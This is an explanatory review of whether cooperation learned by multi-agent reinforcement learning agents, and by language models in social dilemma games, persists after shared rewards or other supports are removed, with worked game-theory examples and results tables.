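# Whether learned cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning survives removal of shared rewards

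## What is removed, and what would count as survival?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. These agents often cooperate because their designers arranged for it, for instance by rewarding every agent for the group's results or by adding a bonus for helpful acts. It is hard to say whether cooperation survives without such arrangements, because few experiments have removed them and then continued training, and because "survives" can mean several things.

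An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's parameters. The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. A Markov game is a setting in which several agents act over many steps and their joint actions change a common state. An agent's individual reward is the reward the environment gives it, before any rewards are shared or added.

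When several agents learn together, an improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for all the others. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this non-stationarity. The simplest agents, independent learners, ignore it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes them as treating one another as part of the environment, without reasoning about how the others learn. Independent learners are the usual baseline in research on cooperation.

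### Three two-player games

A social dilemma is a situation in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection for everyone, yet each agent has some reason to defect. A dilemma with two players and one move each has four payoffs. Both players earn R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. Leibo and colleagues require that R > P, that R > S, and that 2R > T + S. The third condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. They also require that at least one of greed and fear be positive. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss avoided by defecting on a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly that both words stand for payoff differences and imply no emotion.

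*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) holds R at 3 and P at 1 and varies the other two payoffs to produce three standard games.

| Game | T | S | Greed | Fear | Nash equilibria (no randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate; both defect |

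A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. In Chicken, defecting still earns more against a cooperator (3.5 instead of 3), but cooperating earns more against a defector (2 instead of 1). In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 and defecting earns only 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone would drop from 1 to 0, although both would earn 3 if they switched together.

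An agent that follows its individual reward has a reason to leave mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but not in the Stag Hunt.

### Cleanup, Harvest and team tasks

Cooperation is a single action in a one-move game, but Leibo and colleagues argue that in longer games it is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones whose average returns, when the policies play each other, satisfy the inequalities above. Researchers have to choose how to separate the two sets, and Leibo and colleagues use thresholds on a measure of behaviour. In their apple-gathering game, the measure was how often an agent fired a beam that knocks its rival out of play. A policy between the thresholds belongs to neither set.

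Two such dilemmas have become standard. Both are grid worlds, small two-dimensional maps on which agents move one square at a time, and in both an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, in which waste collects in a river and apples stop growing when the river is too dirty. Cleaning benefits everyone in the orchard, but it earns nothing and keeps the cleaner away from the apples. Defection means staying among the apples while others clean. Each episode starts with the river already too dirty for apples to grow, so a group earns nothing if every agent defects. Harvest, which goes back to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), requires restraint. Apples regrow faster when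 there are more apples nearby. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples close by, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An agent that leaves the last apples of a patch gives up reward for the benefit of everyone who comes later. Defection means eating those apples, after which the patch stays bare until the game resets.

The reasons to defect differ between the two games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed cooperators trained on a common reward with defectors trained on individual reward, in varying numbers, and compared their returns. In Cleanup, the reason to defect was greed. Apples needed at least three cleaners, and once enough agents cleaned, a defector earned more than they did. In the open-map version of Harvest, the reason was fear, because an agent did better by cooperating as long as all the others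 cooperated, but a single defector ruined the returns of the rest. This pattern resembles a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation should hold by itself, but it is weak evidence that cooperation would hold in Harvest, because the comparison covers only the policies that training produced. An agent that goes on learning may find another policy that exploits restraint more skilfully. Perolat and colleagues also note that in the standard theory of shared resources, taking more is typically the dominant choice.

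Training with a common reward greatly increases returns in both games. Guo and colleagues report a mean return of 0 in Cleanup when agents learn from individual reward and 970 when they learn from a common one; in open Harvest the figures are 67 and 420. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) still finds that plain independent learners fail in these games. However, all these agents started from scratch, so the results are evidence of how much support helps agents find cooperation, but don't show whether they need it afterwards.

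In a team task, by contrast, all agents have the same reward function, as Du and colleagues define it, like cooks who are paid only when their kitchen sends out a dish. No agent can gain at the group's expense, so there is neither greed nor fear. Learning is still difficult because the agents can't tell from a single team reward whose action earned it, which is the credit assignment problem. If teamwork breaks down after the rewards change, the agents may simply have lost a skill or stopped coordinating. The shared reward also defines the task, so a designer who removes it has to invent individual rewards to replace it, and these may or may not create a dilemma.

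### Four kinds of support

Team reward pays every agent according to the whole group's results. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) trained "prosocial" agents on the group's average return. Rewards can also be partly shared. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) treats team reward as one end of a scale on which each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and the others split the remainder equally; at s = 1/n everyone receives the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if each player receives the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation still brings 3 and mutual defection 1, but a lone defection now brings both players 2. Greed and fear both become −1, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. When the sharing stops, greed and fear return to 1.

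Reward shaping adds reward during training to steer what the agents learn. Hughes and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever an agent was earning more than the others, and in groups of five playing Cleanup, two agents came to do most of the cleaning. Shaping generally changes which policies agents have reason to keep, but potential-based shaping uses a formula that avoids this.

Payments from an outside planner depend on what the players do. The planner of Baumann and colleagues is itself a learning agent that watches the players' actions, pays or fines each of them up to 3 points a round, and learns which payments will push their next updates towards a higher total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its payments soon made greed and fear, the two incentives to defect, negative, so the players no longer faced a dilemma while it was active. Its payments then shrank towards zero because it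 had switched from rewarding cooperation to fining defection, and hardly anyone defected. Small payments are therefore weak evidence that the players no longer need support, since an agent that defected would still be fined.

Partner constraints restrict which partners an agent meets, or how those partners may behave or learn, without changing the agent's rewards. Hughes and colleagues barred some agents in Harvest from gathering apples where few were left. They did this to measure payoffs, but an agent trained only with such partners would never meet one that strips a patch of apples. Removing a partner constraint changes only the partners an agent faces, whereas removing any of the other three supports changes its rewards.

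### Two tests, and what a result has to name

One way to check for survival is to freeze the policies when support ends, stopping all updates, and see whether the agents still cooperate. For three of the four supports, this test can be uninformative because reward normally affects a policy only through learning. If a frozen policy does not take rewards as an input, deleting the shared reward cannot change its behaviour. One exception is the work of Hughes and colleagues, whose agents observe a running average of every player's rewards, so a change in the rewards would change the inputs to their policies. In most cases, a frozen test is informative only if something besides the reward changes, usually the partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test suite built on this principle, in which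 agents play on familiar maps with partners they have never met and do not learn during the test.

The alternative is to let learning continue on each agent's individual reward, which tests whether the agents keep cooperating as their policies change. Baumann and colleagues did this by switching off their planner and training the agents for another 4,000 episodes. Training fresh agents on individual reward is far more common, but it can't replace this test because fresh agents start from roughly random behaviour rather than from cooperation. In a game with two equilibria, such as the Stag Hunt, the starting point can determine which one the agents reach.

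A claim that cooperation "survives" is incomplete unless it states which test the cooperation passed and who the agents' partners were. The Melting Pot suite separates scenarios in which the agents under test outnumber the strangers ("resident" mode) from those in which the strangers are the majority ("visitor" mode). In Cleanup, a group may keep its river clean among its own members but do badly with one outsider in the orchard. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents with an aversion to being ahead were quite exploitable, and that the approach worked in that game only when such agents made up a large part of the group.

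The length of observation also matters, especially when agents keep learning. Perolat and colleagues followed independent learners in Harvest. For about 900 episodes, the agents were too unskilled to deplete the apples. Then they became efficient, depleted the apples, and gathered less than half of what they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, the total rose again and eventually slightly passed its starting level. The experiment doesn't test removal, because these agents never had any support to lose, but it does show that stopping at episode 800, at episode 1,400 or much later would have led to three different conclusions.

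Total reward later recovered because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removes the target from play for 25 steps. With fewer agents eating them, the apples lasted, even though no agent had learned restraint. Total reward can also make cooperation appear to have survived when it has fallen sharply. In Chicken, a single player's defection lowers the joint payoff only from 6 to 5.5, so after Baumann and colleagues switched off the planner, the rate of mutual cooperation fell from 99% to 54% while expected total reward fell only from 5.995 to 5.728.

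Counts of cooperative acts also have faults. Guo and colleagues score Harvest by the number of apples left on the map, and report that strongly altruistic agents can raise this score by hardly eating, which lowers the return. Neither type of measure shows which agents give up reward to help the others. In Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Cleanup groups, where agents received one another's rewards as part of their own, five agents gathered 1,530 apples between them. Two of the five did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. If those agents went on learning from individual reward alone, the two cleaners would have the most to gain by stopping, and no one could have predicted this from the apple total or the state of the river.

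## Does a frozen policy go on cooperating?

Suppose designers stop a shared reward and freeze the agents' policies at the same moment. If the agents keep the same partners and start from the same situations, they will go on cooperating exactly as before, because reward normally enters only through the learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Du and colleagues describe, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it revises the estimate:

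Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and α is the learning rate. When acting, the agent favours the action with the highest estimate. Freezing the policy means setting α to zero, which removes r from the formula and leaves every estimate as it was at the end of training under shared reward. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, but they also use reward only to calculate the adjustment.

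The same reasoning applies to whole episodes. The first state is the same with or without the reward, so the agents choose their first actions with the same probabilities. In a Markov game, the next state depends on the current state and the joint action, not the reward, so the second state and every later one also have the same probabilities. For example, a frozen group in Cleanup that used to send two agents to the river will still do so.

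Continued cooperation by frozen policies would not show whether individual rewards give the agents a reason to cooperate. A pair that learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma under team reward will keep cooperating once frozen, although either player could now earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting, because neither can discover this without further learning. A frozen pair would behave the same way in the Stag Hunt, where neither player has a reason to leave mutual cooperation.

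The argument fails when a policy takes rewards as an input, as Hughes and colleagues' agents did in Cleanup and Harvest. Language models are a more common exception today. Researchers who have a language model play a game usually put the payoffs in the prompt, so changing the stated payoffs changes the model's input and may change its choice, even though its parameters stay fixed. The argument still applies to the reward that trained the model, because that reward does not appear in the prompt.

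In the first edition of Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues let a policy depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions within the episode. A frozen agent can therefore change its behaviour in two ways. New partners or unfamiliar situations can give it observations that it rarely or never had in training. It can also respond to earlier events in the same episode, so cooperation can decline over time even among familiar partners.

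### Frozen agents among strangers

Melting Pot tests the effect of new partners on frozen agents. Leibo and colleagues trained agents on 21 games with three learning algorithms. They trained each algorithm on individual reward and, except in zero-sum games, also trained a "prosocial" variant on group reward. Every agent trained for a billion steps. The new partners were bots that the researchers had trained separately. The score is the average individual return of the agents under test, excluding the bots' returns. This directly tests frozen policies after group reward has ended, but since the end of the reward cannot itself affect them, any difference comes from their new partners.

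The suite includes eight-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Players walk around a map picking up items that each stand for one of the two choices, and two players play a round when one hits the other with a beam. The items a player carries determine its move, so a player with three "cooperate" items and one "defect" item plays a mixture of 75% cooperation and 25% defection. In the Stag Hunt, "stag" is the cooperative choice and "hare" is the safe one.

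The table gives the range of mean returns across the three algorithms. The pattern matters more than the exact values, because the scores date from 2021, each algorithm had only one training run per game, and later work has improved the algorithms.

| Game | Partners in the test | Agents trained on individual reward | Agents trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | the group they trained with | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 |
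| Prisoner's Dilemma | six agents joined by two defectors | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | one agent among seven cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Stag Hunt | the group they trained with | 26.8–29.8 | 25.4–41.6 |
| Stag Hunt | one agent among seven stag players | 29.8–34.2 | 16.4–20.9 |
| Stag Hunt | one agent among seven hare players | 20.8–28.6 | 2.4–6.6 |
| Harvest (open map) | the group they trained with | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 |
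| Harvest (open map) | two strangers who overharvest | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 |
| Harvest (open map) | six strangers who overharvest | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Cleanup | the group they trained with | 0.0 | 36.9–188.6 |
| Cleanup | copies of a single trained agent | 0.0–0.9 | 13.5–20.9 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained on group reward earned between two and a half and just over three times the return of agents trained on self-interest when they played among themselves. Two defectors in a group of eight eliminated that advantage. In Harvest, the loss grew with the number of strangers. With two overharvesting strangers, the cooperative agents kept at most a small part of their lead, and with six they earned less than agents that had never learned restraint.

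Leibo and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. Agents trained on group reward had met only cooperators, so they never learned to respond to defectors, who could exploit them. Training under randomised social preferences is one proposed remedy. But exploitation doesn't explain all the losses in the table. A group-reward agent that joined seven cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned about 6, less than a third of what it earned with its training partners, although hardly any of the cooperators defected. Among seven stag players in the Stag Hunt, it also earned less than with its training partners, and less than a self-interested agent in the same position.

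A likely reason is that agents on these maps must do more than choose to cooperate. They have to find the right items, meet a partner and start the encounter, and their return depends on how many encounters they complete as well as on what they choose. A group that trains together for a billion steps can settle into habits that agents from outside the group do not share. The loss among cooperators therefore looks more like a failure to coordinate than a weaker tendency to cooperate, though the scores alone cannot prove it.

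A frozen agent can also score low because it keeps cooperating with a defector, so the strangers' earnings are a better guide to whether it still cooperates. Leibo and colleagues measured these earnings in the scenarios where the strangers were not outnumbered. On average, strangers earned more alongside agents trained on group reward, and far more in Chicken. The main exceptions were games about running chemical reactions or a kitchen together, where the group-reward agents had trained poorly. So cooperation seems to have survived the change of partners fairly often, with much of the benefit going to the strangers.

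In Cleanup, a frozen group can fail even without strangers. In one test, copies of a single trained agent filled every place in the game. The algorithm that had earned 188.6 per agent in its original group earned 13.5, although nobody had changed the agents' parameters or introduced a defector. Leibo and colleagues designed this test partly to expose division of labour, and specialisation is the obvious explanation. If some agents had learned to clean and others to gather, a group of only gatherers would have no one to clean the river. Deploying several frozen copies of a cooperative team's highest earner may therefore lose the cooperation that produced the earnings.

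### Later results, and what a high score can hide

Results for group reward are somewhat better in the second edition of the suite. Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios and ran each training procedure three times. Agents trained on group reward still did worse overall than self-interested ones, but they did best in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two of the three versions of Harvest. In Cleanup, no other agents did significantly better than random. In the first edition, in 2021, group-reward agents had done badly with strangers in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The new edition changed the algorithms, the games and the scenarios together, so it is impossible to say which change reversed the result. The simplest of the three algorithms also moved from last place to first, probably because it had gained a component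 that rescales rewards. The claim that group reward makes agents do badly with strangers is now less settled than it seemed after the first edition, at least for social dilemmas.

Agapiou and colleagues also warn that their scores can be misleading. They rescale them so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The top benchmark is usually an "exploiter", an agent trained on individual reward in that very scenario. In several scenarios, including one in Cleanup, the exploiter did no better than random, which makes every other agent look good. In Coins, a game where an agent can gain by taking coins at its partner's expense, random play did so badly that all the trained agents scored high, but when the researchers watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

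A contest built on the suite raised the same problem. According to its host, AIcrowd, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised it to find out how well agents adapt their cooperation to partners they have never met. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round tested their entries on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated which abilities accounted for the results.

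In the contest, 81,600 episode scores from 26 entries showed no trend from one episode to the next, as expected of policies that do not learn during the test. This is the closest the contest comes to confirming that frozen policies keep their behaviour across episodes.

For the main analysis, they used the contest organisers' labels for each scenario, which recorded whether it called for abilities such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They kept seven of the 16 labels and fitted a statistical model to each entry. The model treats the entry's expected score in a scenario as the product of seven factors, one for each label. Each factor is the entry's estimated level of that ability if the scenario calls for it, and otherwise a base rate for how well the entry does when the ability isn't needed.

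The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, so their advantage came largely from situations that required little cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries reciprocated more and followed conventions more readily than some entries ranked above them. The winning entry used rules its makers had written by hand for particular games. A team could therefore do well in a contest about cooperation without a policy that cooperates particularly well.

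The organisers' labels were sparse, and the model predicted scores poorly for several entries, so Tešić and colleagues drew ability profiles only where it explained more than a quarter of the variation. They also kept only labels associated with lower scores among the better entries, so it is less surprising that these entries did best when those labels were absent. The study doesn't test the removal of support, because teams could train their agents however they liked. It is still relevant because it shows that a good return with unfamiliar agents is poor evidence that cooperation has survived.

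### Cooperation can decline while the parameters stay fixed

Partners who know each other can also stop cooperating without any learning, if their policies respond to the past. Leibo and colleagues included an extreme example in their Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Their "grim reciprocators" cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everybody until the episode ends. Each bot that starts defecting can therefore trigger others, and a few defections by one visitor are enough to make all the bots soon defect, even though their parameters never change.

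A milder rule produces a slower decline. If everyone in a group starts by giving 80% of their money to a common pool and then gives 90% of the previous round's average, giving falls to about 47% after five rounds and 28% after ten, even though each member follows the same fairly generous rule throughout. Experiments with people have linked falling contributions to this kind of imperfect matching.

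Language models are well suited to such responses because they read the record of earlier rounds before each choice. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training on a group's reward carries over to new games. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. In training, one copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight more copies as specialists, which worked together on software, science, finance and other tasks. The researchers trained every agent on the summed rewards of all the agents in its organisation, without estimating who had contributed what. They also added penalties, for example for faulty use of tools. In one fifth of the training attempts, a single agent worked alone.

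The researchers saved frozen copies of the model at ten points during 200 steps of training and had them play social dilemmas that had not been part of the training. In the public goods game, players decide how much of an endowment to give to a pool that benefits everyone. The average contribution rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100. It fell to 31% at step 150, stayed between 31% and 47% until step 180, and ended at 50% to 53%. The last checkpoint contributed about as much as the first, and far less than the one at step 100.

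Every checkpoint began its games generously, but later checkpoints stayed generous for less time. From step 150 onwards, nobody gave anything in the final round in 71% of the games, compared with 23% at step 100. Contributions fell between the first and last rounds even though the players were copies of one model whose parameters never changed during play. Contributions can drop in the last round because players who know that the game is ending have no future cooperation to protect. But average contributions over whole games also fell sharply between steps 100 and 150, so the decline wasn't confined to the last round.

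When the game included a stage that let players punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint. At step 150, the same parameters produced contributions at least three times as high with punishment as without it. This comparison comes closer to removing support from a frozen agent than any comparison of training rewards does, because the players could read in the rules that punishment was possible. But the comparison is between separate games, and no group lost punishment partway through, so the results don't show whether players who had become used to contributing under the threat of punishment would continue without it.

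Cooperation declined more steadily in the Stag Hunt. Eight players chose between hunting a stag, which they caught only if at least six of them joined, and hunting a hare for a sure payoff. Over training, the share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful stag hunts in a three-round game fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Since nobody gains by leaving a successful hunt, the decline suggests fear that too few others would join, rather than greed.

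Stag choices also seem to have clustered in some games or rounds. If each of the eight players had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, at least six would have done so in only about 24% of rounds. The actual success rate was 49%. Clustering would be expected if players responded to earlier successes and failures, and the agents' written reasoning contains examples of this. In one game at step 180, only four players hunted the stag in the first round, and two of the agents then chose the hare because six hunters now seemed unlikely.

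Zarov and colleagues found little sign that the model had become more selfish. In the Stag Hunt, the share of agents that mentioned the safety of the sure payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to 96–100% from step 150 onwards, while openly self-interested language did not increase. Written reasoning is only weak evidence of what causes a choice, but here it fits the game's structure.

Results in the other games were mixed. In a shared fishery, agents at every checkpoint asked for close to the sustainable quota stated in the instructions, at most 6% above it, and the stock never collapsed. In a contest between two teams, the share of their budget that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% by steps 150 to 165. They mostly kept the savings or gave them to their own team, and a pool that would have helped all eight players never received more than 1%.

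In another scenario, eight crew members shared a limited supply of air, and two had to leave for the rest to survive. Enough of them left in time at every checkpoint up to step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews failed. Both crews drew lots, but most of those drawn declined to go, and no one else volunteered before the air ran out. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation held where the rules enforced it or where it benefited the agents within the episode, and weakened where it depended on trust. The fishery fits this conclusion less well, because no agent there ever reported another, though a stated quota may have given the agents an obvious figure to agree on.

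The researchers never withdrew the collective reward during training, so these results don't test its removal. Giving fell after step 100 while the reward was still in place. If anything, this weakens the idea that rewarding a group teaches a general willingness to cooperate that could survive without the reward. But the experiment can't establish that the collective reward caused the decline, because the researchers did not train a matching model on single-agent work for comparison, and the time limit on tasks, the mix of tasks and the amount of data per step also changed during training. The earliest checkpoint in these games is from step 50, so the results do not show how the model played before reinforcement learning began.

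### What a longer record does

Agents in a repeated game respond to the history they can see, so the length of that history could itself change their behavior. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied this length for seven families of language models, each released in three versions: a base model trained only to predict text, a version then trained on demonstrations of good answers, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last two rounds in one condition and at most the last 40 in the other. The prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and did not reveal when play would stop, so a known last round can't explain the results.

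In the six games with two possible actions, seeing 40 rounds of history instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of about 8 percentage points in the models trained on demonstrations and about 11 points in the aligned ones. Cooperation fell in all 14 of these models. Base models lost about 1 point on average, though in five of the seven families they cooperated slightly more. The parameters, the game and the payoffs were the same in both conditions. Every player in a group had the longer record, and each player's choices became part of what the others saw next, so the figures describe how whole groups changed rather than how one agent reacts to a fixed history.

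The payoffs written in the prompt also affected cooperation. In the public goods game with the longer record, each player received a fraction of every unit contributed to the pool. Lowering that fraction from 0.8 to 0.4, the highest and lowest values used, reduced giving by the aligned models from 42.2% to 31.4%, but by base models only from 59.8% to 57.2%. Cooperation also differed between games in the way their incentives would suggest. Aligned models cooperated between 8.7% and 11.7% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma about paying to help others, where defecting always earns more in the current round. They cooperated between 70.4% and 85.2% of the time in a game like the Stag Hunt, where a joint project succeeds if enough players join.

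Base models cooperated more than the later versions, but this may be weak evidence that their cooperation is robust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they helped about 54% of the time at both the highest and the lowest benefit, which is close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two actions at random. If a model's choices depend little on the payoffs, they will also change little when the payoffs favor defection.

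This evidence bears only indirectly on the removal of shared rewards, because none of the seven families was trained on a group reward that developers later removed. Most of the extra sensitivity to long records was already present after training on demonstrations, before any optimisation for preferences or rewards, so it doesn't depend on the loss of a reward. The evidence is relevant to how researchers test frozen agents. When Liu and colleagues gave models identical records of past play, the models' choices still depended on whether the instructions described a final round or a game that might continue. A language model that cooperates in a short trial, with little history in view and more rounds to come, may therefore cooperate noticeably less in a long one, even without further training.

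## Why does further learning end cooperation in some games and not in others?

When agents keep learning after shared rewards are removed, every update follows their individual rewards. If an agent would earn more by cooperating slightly less often, its updates make it cooperate less. A short calculation shows when this happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

### The gradient for a learner with one parameter

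Suppose each player's policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and the player cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At θ = 0 the player cooperates half the time, at θ = 5 about 99.3% of the time, and no finite θ makes cooperation certain. The players remember nothing from earlier rounds. Baumann and colleagues used learners of this kind. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the player's expected payoff is

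V = p[qR + (1 − q)S] + (1 − p)[qT + (1 − q)P]

The first bracket is the average payoff from cooperating and the second is the average payoff from defecting. The difference between them is the advantage of cooperating:

A = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P) = −[q × greed + (1 − q) × fear]

A gradient learner changes θ in proportion to the slope of V. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), each step adds η p(1 − p)A to θ, where η is the step size. Because p(1 − p) is always positive, the player cooperates more after the step if A is positive and less if A is negative.

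| Game | Advantage of cooperating (A) | A if the partner always cooperates | Where learning leads from near-complete cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 1 − 1.5q | −0.5 | one cooperates, one defects |
| Stag Hunt | 2q − 1 | +1 | both cooperate |

When the partner almost always cooperates, q is close to 1 and the fear term nearly disappears, so for these learners greed determines whether established cooperation lasts. Fear affects how much the players must already cooperate for learning to lead them to full cooperation.

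In the Stag Hunt, the reason to defect is fear that the partner will defect. Cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. If the two players' probabilities of cooperating sum to 1, their updates are equal and opposite, so the sum stays at 1. Pairs that start with a higher sum end in mutual cooperation, and pairs that start with a lower sum end in mutual defection. With the same payoffs and learning rule, two players who each start at 25% therefore learn to defect, while two who start at 99% keep cooperating.

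In Chicken, cooperating earns a higher reward than defecting only when q, the probability that the other player cooperates, is below two thirds. Two players near full cooperation therefore both start to defect more. If one player's probability of cooperating falls below two thirds first, the other does better by cooperating and starts to cooperate more again. Two identical players would settle at cooperating two thirds of the time, but any small difference between them grows until one cooperates and the other defects.

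The same idea applies to larger games. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) calls a Nash equilibrium stable if the agents' combined gradient points back towards it from all nearby policies. It relies on a 2022 theorem by Giannou and colleagues, which shows that ordinary policy-gradient learning converges with probability 1 to an equilibrium that meets a somewhat stronger version of this condition, if the agents start close enough to it and their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem doesn't apply to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in either game.

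In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study whole populations playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in which greed and fear are always equal, as they are here. They prove that if agents either keep the same partner throughout an episode or switch after every round, the average updates lead the population to pure defection from any initial mix of cooperation rates. This includes a population that had learned to cooperate 99% of the time under a shared reward. The proof assumes that policies don't respond to a partner's earlier actions, and the result can change when agents keep or leave partners based on how those partners behave.

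### A slow decline can look like survival

The sign of A determines the direction of learning but not how long a change takes. Converting a change in θ into a change in p introduces a second factor of p(1 − p), so the cooperation rate changes by about η p²(1 − p)²A per step. Russell and colleagues derive the same form, with an extra factor of 2 because their learner has a separate parameter for each action. A player who almost always cooperates hardly ever tries defecting, so it learns very slowly that defecting earns a higher reward. At p = 0.9935, the cooperation rate falls about 1,500 times more slowly than at p = 0.5.

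In the Prisoner's Dilemma A is always −1, so the time can be worked out exactly. The number of steps from one cooperation rate to a lower one is [F(start) − F(end)]/η, where

F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln[p/(1 − p)]

A natural starting point is p = 0.9935, because two players who each cooperate with that probability both cooperate in 98.7% of rounds, as Baumann and colleagues' players did just before the planner was removed.

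| Fall in the player's cooperation rate | Steps needed | Steps if η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9935 to 0.99 | 54/η | 5,400 |
| 0.99 to 0.9 | 95/η | 9,500 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 13/η | 1,300 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 13/η | 1,300 |

The cooperation rate takes about 162/η steps to fall to one half, and only about 13/η more to fall to one tenth. A researcher who stopped after 100/η steps would find the player still cooperating 98% of the time, in a game where cooperating is never to its advantage. The time this takes also depends heavily on how thoroughly the player had learned to cooperate. Starting from p = 0.999, the rate takes about 1,013/η steps to reach one half, roughly six times as long. Longer training under support could therefore make cooperation look more robust when it has only delayed the decline.

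This illustration doesn't reproduce the time scale of the planner experiment. With the step size of 0.01 that Baumann and colleagues report, the formula predicts about 98% mutual cooperation after 4,000 steps, but in the experiment cooperation had almost vanished by then. Their learners evidently changed their policies several times faster than the formula implies. The delay would also be shorter for an algorithm that keeps some random exploration in the policy, since the player would start further from p = 1.

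### Switching off the planner

The experiment by Baumann and colleagues is the most direct test of removal. The planner's payments do not count towards the total reward it tries to raise, so they affect that total only by changing what the players learn. At each step, the planner predicts how each player will update θ given the current payments, and estimates what the total reward would be after those updates:

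V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V/∂θ₂

Here V is the total reward and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the predicted updates. The planner adjusts its payments to increase this estimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation loses 1 and gives the partner 3, a net gain of 2 for the pair. The planner therefore learns to make payments that increase θ. A small cost term discourages unnecessarily large payments.

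The planner was a single-layer neural network with access to the players' exact payoffs and gradients. Both players initially cooperated 25% of the time. The table gives the mean rate of mutual cooperation over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets for the final stage.

| Stage | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 episodes from scratch, never any planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
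| 4,000 episodes with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 further episodes after switch-off | 0.48% (±0.4) | 53.8% (±29.4) | 99.6% (±0.0) |

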